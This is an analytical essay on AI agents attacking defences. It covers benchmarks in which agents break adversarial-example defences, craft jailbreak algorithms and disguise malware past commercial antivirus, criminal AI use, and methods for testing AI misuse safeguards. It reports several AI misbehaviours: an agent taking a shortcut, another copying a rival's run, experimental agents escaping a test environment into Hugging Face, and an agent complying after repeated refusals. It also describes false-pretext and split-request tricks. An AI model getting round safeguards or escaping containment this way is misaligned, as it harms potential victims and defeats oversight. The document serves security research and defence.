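Breaking a published defence takes skill, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed when they had to find a way around each kind of obfuscated gradient. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI agents could break such defences by themselves. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within a fixed limit. It succeeded if the model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

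The team wanted real research code, which is often untidy and poorly documented. They started from more than 600,000 papers, selected 211 with varied defences and public code, and managed to run the code of 46. Some of these papers had more than one implementation, so the team ended up with 51 real defences. They added 24 that had been rewritten for Google's self-study course on the subject to make them easy to analyse.

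The first results appeared in March 2025. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model and a combination of several agents.

| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

A test made up only of exercises would have misleadingly ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet well above its successor and almost level with Opus 4, even though Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as Sonnet did.

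General-purpose coding agents had broken nothing, so the team built an agent that followed the steps a human expert would take. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and completed an attack on 11. It never found the right fix for an obfuscated gradient. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Money was hardly an obstacle, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

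All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are best treated as a minimum for today's agents. But the agents had the defence's full code, which few criminals have. Carlini and colleagues also note that attackers gain little from a language model where ready-made tools already exploit common flaws.

More recent agents can improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with a library of 33 published attacks on language models, proposed new algorithms, tested them and built on the results. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 unseen harmful requests past an OpenAI model that screens for harmful content, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack. Against a Meta model trained to ignore instructions hidden in text, the best new algorithms succeeded every time, while the best published attack succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

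Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known ideas. An agent that started with only one published method did much worse, even with internet access. Human researchers also intervened. They changed the target model when progress stalled, told one agent to stop using a shortcut, and rewound a run in which an agent had begun copying from another. Some months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had advised that thorough tests of language-model defences should include human attackers as well as automated ones.

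This is good evidence that AI can do part of a specialist's work. But every attack in the study required the target's gradients. Although the algorithms worked on models that the agents hadn't seen during development, an attacker would still need each new target's weights, which rules out most commercial malware detectors.

### Agents against antivirus products

Tests on commercial security software are closer to what criminals need. In 2025 Avery, a researcher at the security company Outflank, trained a small language model to write disguised malware, using Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's reactions as feedback. Its files got completely past Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need 12 or 13 files on average to get one through.

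*Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025) gives computing costs of $250 for the initial training and $1,100 for the trial and error against Defender. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* (2025) reports a total of around $1,600 and three months of work. The expert's time probably cost more. At $250 a day, 65 working days would cost about $16,000, which fits the remark by Konstantin Berlin of Sophos that engineering is the expensive part. But an attacker who obtained the finished model could skip most of that work.

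This is also a clear case of AI optimising against a deployed detector, though the AI used the product's responses rather than its gradients. The attacker was a researcher, as in the Cylance and Proofpoint cases.

A year later, off-the-shelf models did much better in a different test. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave five lightweight models three well-known remote-control programs of the kind intruders install. An agent had to disguise a program so that it would run on a Windows computer protected by one of six commercial products, carry out a command and transfer files. It could first test its file on an unprotected computer, and had up to ten rounds to get past the product. Without disguise, the programs had passed only three of 18 tests.

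The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs, or 79%. The researchers retested each successful file one to four weeks later, after giving the product a day to update.

| Product | Runs that succeeded | Files that still worked later |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trend Micro | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Kaspersky | 13 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
| Elastic | 13 of 15 | 10 of 13 |
| Sophos | 11 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
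| Bitdefender | 5 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

These figures don't show that 79% of AI-disguised malware would succeed in a real company. The researchers ran each combination only once, and they counted a product as beaten if it raised an alarm without stopping the program, though in a company an analyst might have acted on that alarm. The first checks also watched the program for less than two minutes.

Berlin predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. In the later tests, all 11 files that got past Sophos still did so weeks afterwards. But the researchers had run them only in a laboratory, so Sophos had much less to detect than it would in a mass campaign.

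Disguising a program could also backfire. Bitdefender let one of the three programs run undisguised, but only one of the five agents produced a disguised version that worked there. Aghakhani's team had found something similar with well-known packers.

### Knowledge mattered more than search

Yuan and colleagues gave the agents a collection of publicly known evasion techniques. For two of the models, they also tested the effect of removing parts of the help, with 18 runs in each condition.

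| Help given to the agent | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Known techniques and detailed feedback | 17 | 15 |
| Known techniques and pass-or-fail feedback | 14 | 14 |
| Known techniques, first attempt only | 14 | 14 |
| Detailed feedback without the supplied techniques | 13 | 9 |

Differences of one to three runs could easily be chance. But if the agents had been searching for weaknesses as a black-box attack does, limiting them to one attempt should have made them succeed much less often, and it didn't. Across all five models, 58 of the 71 successful runs needed only one test against the product. Removing the supplied techniques reduced success more, at least for GLM. Of the 71 successful files, 50 used the same known approach.

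The agents were therefore more like the winners of the 2020 malware contest, who relied on simple tricks they already knew, than like McFadden's program for Android malware, which learned a strategy from a substitute detector. The agents did supply expertise, but only in disguising files.

That strengthens the relative-price objection. Suppose the wrappers in the cost example got 79% of files through instead of 30%. The custom attack's extra income would fall from $9,000 to $1,650, and AI would have to cut both costs more than elevenfold before the attack paid off. If the criminal could send more packed files instead, the costs would have to fall more than 200-fold. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the 79% is a laboratory rate and is probably too high for a campaign, where products see many copies of the same file. But they show how much the case for computed attacks depends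 on ordinary disguises failing.

### What criminals have done with AI

Companies that track attackers report a similar pattern. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described malware in active use that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, the group reported that attackers were using AI to carry out reconnaissance, deceive victims and develop malware faster.

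In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a criminal exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The group's analysts believed AI had helped to find the flaw and develop the exploit, the first such case they had seen. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass the second step of a login. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have stopped them.

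The May report also covers AI-written camouflage. Two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of code whose only apparent purpose was to make the malware look harmless, much like the common text strings added to the password stealer in the toy example. One had 32 separate pieces of code that checked whether the computer was on daylight saving time. The other had comments identifying blocks of code that the program never used.

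Some cases support the claim that AI helps attackers with little skill. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2025 disclosure by Anthropic that someone with only basic programming skills used an advanced model to develop and sell ransomware that evaded detection. Criminals who bought it could benefit without using AI themselves. Since at least August 2026, attackers have used ARTEX, a free tool that automates several stages of a break-in. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once.

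Automation has advanced quickly. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. When it was published in September, Google had not seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), Google had found one that discovered and exploited software flaws without a person directing each step.

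But the methods are mostly familiar. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, not necessarily doing anything new. Even OpenAI's experimental agents, which escaped a test environment in July 2026 and entered parts of the AI platform Hugging Face, used exposed credentials and software flaws, Khaama Press reports, so they did not need to fool a classifier with a computed input.

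None of these cases shows a criminal using a detector's scores or gradients to choose changes. The closest is PROMPTFLUX, a malware family that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code to try to avoid detection. These rewrites are guesses unless someone tests them against a detector and uses the results. Attackers linked to North Korea sent Gemini thousands of prompts to analyse software flaws and check exploits, but they were looking for working exploits, not for a classifier's mistakes.

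Google sees only what people ask Gemini and what its investigators find after a break-in. It would miss a criminal who computed attacks privately with an open model unless someone recovered the tools.

Attackers also face the cost of advanced models and computing power, which Google, quoted by Help Net Security, names among their main barriers. Criminals have found ways to lower this cost. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes programs that repeatedly open accounts to exploit free trials, and brokers who sell anonymous access. *BypassGym* used lightweight models, so an attacker who only wants to disguise files may not need an expensive one. Refusals were also a minor barrier, occurring in only four of the 90 runs. In one of these, the agent refused 35 times before it succeeded. Criminals also get around refusals with false pretexts, such as claiming to be security researchers.

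### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same tools to examine files that once needed a human expert. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) describes Project Ire, a Microsoft agent that takes a program apart and decides whether it is malicious without any information about its origin. Microsoft tried it on about 4,000 difficult files that its automated systems hadn't classified. An agent like this could reduce how long a new disguise works, especially for malware sent to only a few victims, which might otherwise never reach an analyst.

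AI also helps companies find and repair software flaws before criminals do. This advantage is partly offset because attackers can learn about a flaw from its repair. The autonomous system that Google found in November compared software before and after an update to work out what the update had fixed. Customers who install updates slowly may therefore be worse off than before.

Defenders benefit when many attackers use the same AI tools and so produce similar attacks. If the six products had blocked the approach shared by 50 of the successful files in *BypassGym*, and the agents had found no alternative, successful runs would have dropped from 71 to 21. Some agents would probably have found one, since agents had changed approach after a failure in seven of the successful runs. Security companies could also explain less about why they block a file, but customers need explanations to investigate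 attacks, and detailed feedback gave the two tested models only four more successes in 36 runs than a plain pass or fail.

According to ETV Bharat, the AI tools criminals used in 2026 still gave up stealth for speed, leaving traces in network traffic and code that made them easier to spot. Researchers expect the tools to become harder to spot as they improve.

### Signs that computed attacks are becoming worthwhile

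A rise in AI-assisted attacks would not show that sophisticated evasion is spreading, because faster password theft would also cause one. A direct test would give the same agent the same budget twice, once to pack files with known techniques and once to compute changes to them using a substitute detector. If the files with computed changes got through much more often, or kept working much longer after wide distribution, the relative-price objection would be much weaker.

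Another sign would be crypting services charging more for disguises computed against a detector, and customers continuing to pay. Police who seize such a service might find a trained substitute model or stored detector scores on its servers. That would be much stronger evidence than a strange-looking file, which could result from guesswork.

Security companies could watch for a change in the files themselves. Berlin's argument depends on analysts finding a pattern shared by all the files one tool produces. If AI tools began to produce thousands of working files with no such pattern, engineering would no longer be the hard part, whether or not attackers had used gradients.

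## What does the gap teach about testing AI safeguards against misuse?

Like makers of malware detectors, companies that run AI assistants can test their safeguards against likely attackers or against the strongest attack anyone can devise. Simple attacks work well on assistants too, which is a good reason to test with realistic attackers. But ignoring the strongest attacks is harder to justify for assistants, because a bypass is easy to copy and one success could do far more harm than a stolen password.

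### From a malware detector to an assistant

Attackers seeking harmful help may be lone amateurs, criminal businesses or state intelligence services. With a commercial assistant, they can usually submit requests and read the answers but can't see the model's weights. The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers may check each request and answer. The company can also ask for proof of identity, ban accounts and retrain its models on the bypasses it discovers. These defences are more like Facebook's four layers than the single classifier in most research papers, and they may likewise miss the same attacks as one another.

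The value of a successful attack is harder to state when the attacker isn't after money. A defence should deter fraudsters if beating it costs more than the fraud brings in, but no cost is certain to deter someone planning mass harm, because they aren't trying to make a profit.

### What Microsoft's testers found

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, whose testers play the attacker. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team records who the attacker is, which techniques they use, which weakness these exploit and what harm results. The "attacker" may be an ordinary user who sets off a failure by accident, a case that security threat models usually leave out.

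One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". They adapt the slogan from Dagstuhl, suggesting that real attackers "prompt engineer", or choose their words carefully. For this they cite Apruzzese and colleagues, whose evidence came from phishing pages and didn't involve language models.

In their own operations, which are more relevant, the testers found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. One model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when they were part of an image. In another operation, the testers got a model to take part in a simulated scam by telling it that nobody would be harmed. In a third, they found that a video service relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program. An attacker could have used a malicious file to gain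 access to the company's internal resources without having to fool a model.

These operations show that an attacker can manage without gradients, but they don't show how attackers actually behave. Bullwinkel and colleagues also give no success rates for the comparison. Their remark that handmade jailbreaks circulate far more widely on forums than computed ones is closer to evidence about behaviour, although many of the people posting them may be hobbyists.

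### Misuse that developers have caught

Developers can see some real attackers because the attackers' requests pass through their servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals out for money, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals.

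Some real attacks bear directly on how to test safeguards. Intruders linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's API key, a code that lets software use an AI service on a customer's account, and one of them used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Identity checks and bans on the attacker's own accounts do little against someone who uses another customer's key. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. This automates the trial and error that Scan4You's customers paid for, and it requires knowing only whether the malware was detected.

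Other methods make a harmful request look innocent. An attacker can give a false pretext, like the reassurance that Microsoft's testers gave, or divide a harmful task into questions that each seem harmless, so that a classifier checking one request at a time has nothing to flag. A test set of openly harmful requests would miss both methods.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. Its broader study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The study included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify their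 techniques. We can't learn much from either source about people whose misuse nobody noticed, though theirs are the methods a tester would most like to know.

### From measured effort to remaining risk

A developer can't tell from accounts of past misuse whether its safeguards are good enough to release a new model. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which proposes five steps for deciding this. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers it has in mind, much as Apruzzese and colleagues asked researchers to do. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and finally judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute also wants outsiders to review that judgement.

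A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's inability to do harm from those based on measures to control it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a case of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attacker in that case is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

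Experts first write a set of harmful requests that a novice attacker would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers from the model. The developer records how long each answer takes to get and grades it from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). The testers should be more skilled than the novices, with at least the same resources and a large reward for success. If a tester's account would have been banned, the tester keeps working, but the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to the recorded time. A separate team measures how long that takes, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use, such as stealing an API key.

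The next step turns hours into risk:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ the average damage from a success. The function $f_T(t)$ describes how much time people are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's equation for the first case prints the success curve of the unguarded assistant by mistake.)

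Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

A novice who makes $Q$ requests a day to an unguarded assistant needs $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes $E(r)$ days longer, where $E(r)$ is the time needed to get past them, as predicted from the red team's results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices make an attempt each year. Eighty give up after 40 days and 20 after 120 days. Each day's worth of useful work requires three requests, and getting each request past the safeguards takes an extra day. A day's worth of work therefore takes four days, so those who give up after 40 days get only as far as they would have in 10 days without safeguards, and those who give up after 120 days get as far as they would have in 30.

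| Situation | Chance of success in 40 days | Chance of success in 120 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 0.15% | 0.03 |

The assistant adds 0.34 successes a year without safeguards, or about one every three years, and 0.01 a year with them, or one every hundred years. If each success did $10 billion of damage, safeguards would reduce the expected added damage from $3.4 billion to $100 million a year. The developer would compare the $100 million with a limit set in advance.

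The number of people who start doesn't change in this model. Safeguards deter them by making 80 of the 100 run out of patience before they make any progress. All the remaining risk comes from the 20 persistent people, so if there were 40, the added risk would double. Nobody has good data on how many such people exist, so the developer would have to ask experts.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. A real attacker could skip the best-guarded questions and look for those answers elsewhere.

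### When one bypass opens everything

The example assumes that the attacker loses a day on every request. A universal jailbreak, a method that works for nearly any request, has to be found only once. If finding it took a day and it kept working, the 120-day attempts would take only one day longer, and the risk would return almost to 0.36. The time to a first success can therefore be a misleading measure of the delay over the whole attempt, which is the delay that matters.

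Most published figures are for the first successful jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in the time the Institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, and adds that every system tested remained vulnerable. Seven hours is a large improvement against casual users who give up quickly, but it is trivial for someone prepared to spend four months unless the developer keeps fixing the vulnerabilities.

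Clymer's hypothetical developer retrains its models on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If each update worked and the attacker had to repeat a seven-hour search for every day of useful work, the attempt would take nearly twice as long. The talk *Safeguards in 2025+* makes a similar case for rapid response. Preventing jailbreaks forever will probably be too hard, but making lasting malicious access harder looks more achievable.

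These hours are also the time experts needed. A novice would presumably need longer to find a bypass but might need only minutes to copy one, which is why the developer Clymer describes lets its red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against them, using a toolkit that automatically recombines known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks. Finding one that worked across every domain tested cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that an attacker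 using its method would have to spend more than $14,000.

Even $14,000 is within the budget of Clymer's novice, who may have almost $30,000. But it is a lower bound, and it is the cost of a search with FAR.AI's own tools, which a novice would first have to build or obtain. On the other hand, the headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

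### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone white-box access, so the practitioners' objection that attackers never see the model no longer applies. Many of the layers of protection are lost too, since the developer can't ban an account or update a copy that someone has already downloaded. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Attackers can also fine-tune an open model, or train it further, until it stops refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning software computes gradients with respect to the weights rather than the input, so attackers may be using gradients without knowing what they are.

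An assistant also gives faster feedback than most security systems, because a user can see at once whether it has refused. The answer is itself what the attacker wanted, whereas malware that passes a detector still has to carry out the attack. But a novice who gets an answer may not know whether it is right. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that people without expertise struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

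Copying is easier too, because a jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste. The attacker can also take the same request to another company. A post on Facebook has to pass every layer of defence, but a person choosing among assistants needs only one that fails. The cost of an attack is therefore the lowest cost of breaking any sufficiently capable model. On FAR.AI's figures, raising the cost of breaking the strongest model from $14,000 to $100,000 would not stop an attacker who could get the same help from a rival model for $58.

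If a developer's safety case includes a rival's poorly guarded model in the "world without the assistant", the developer can truthfully claim that its own product adds little risk. Every developer could make that argument while the total risk stayed high.

The largest difference between AI misuse and malware or fraud is how much harm one success can do. An antivirus company misses malware every day and stays in business, and a defence that cuts a fraudster's success rate from 10% to 1% is useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues take this economic view, describing the aim of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. But if one success could kill thousands of people, a 1% success rate might still be intolerable, and reporting only the average would hide the problem.

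### Harder to define than a changed picture

Because of these differences, safeguards need more worst-case testing, but the worst case is also harder to specify than it was for images. Rando and colleagues argue that the problems researchers study in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones, and that another decade of work may bring little progress.

In the standard evasion problem, $\varepsilon$ limited how much an attacker could change the input, and a wrong label counted as success. Neither has an obvious equivalent when testing safeguards against misuse. An attacker can submit any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage makes it produce harmful text, but the attacker learns nothing new. Some attackers may also change the model itself. That assumption would have been pointless for image classifiers,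 because anyone allowed to retrain one could ruin it.

Evaluation is often vague in the same way. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when its content is harmless. A defence that filters answers the same way the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks the judge misses. A model that refuses everything also looks perfectly safe. And because companies update their models without announcing it, another team may be unable to repeat a result.

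Rando and colleagues also point out that automated gradient-based attacks found worse cases than people did for images, but skilled people were still finding the strongest attacks on language models when the paper first appeared in February 2025. Text is harder to attack automatically because it is made of separate words and symbols, which are hard to adjust in small steps. For language models, the attacker who "just guesses" was therefore also the best available approximation to the worst case. Automation has improved since, as *Claudini* and FAR.AI's toolkit show, but a test that used only automated attacks could still miss what a patient person would find.

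One objection Rando and colleagues consider is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can assemble the forbidden knowledge from answers to harmless questions. Another objection is that researchers have finally turned from toy problems to real ones, much as Gilmer and colleagues had wanted. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can define harm exactly. But they want researchers to state whether a paper is about practical security or scientific understanding, and they think scientific understanding requires narrow, formal problems.

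### Realistic attackers first, worst cases where harm is extreme

The practitioners' advice applies well to AI safeguards against fraud, spam and most cybercrime. A company learns most from testing the whole product with the methods people already use, including false pretexts, tasks split across several requests, stolen keys and flaws in ordinary software. An occasional successful computed attack adds little harm when easier methods work every day.

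When an AI system could help someone build biological weapons or cause similar harm, its developer can't wait to see what attackers do. Under the worst-case approach, skilled testers get time, money and knowledge of the safeguards, and their success counts as a warning even if no known criminal could repeat it. The AI Security Institute reports that such biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and helped the developers fix critical ones. The developers could fix these without knowing whether an attacker would ever have found them.

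Developers already seem to concentrate their protection in this way. In one model that Davies describes, a jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful requests. An average over all categories would have hidden this difference.

Layered safeguards are harder to test. Rando and colleagues concede that complex, partly secret defences have protected users, but warn that secrecy prevents outsiders from testing them rigorously. Giving selected testers full access under an agreement would partly solve this problem, but other researchers still could not check the results.

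Clymer and colleagues also apply worst-case reasoning to the developer's response. They simulate a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection, to estimate how long the risk would take to exceed the limit. With their example settings, this takes three months because novices still need time to use what they learn. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. The calculation doesn't work for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, since an attacker could do the damage before anyone noticed the bypass. Clymer and colleagues leave those threats as an open problem.
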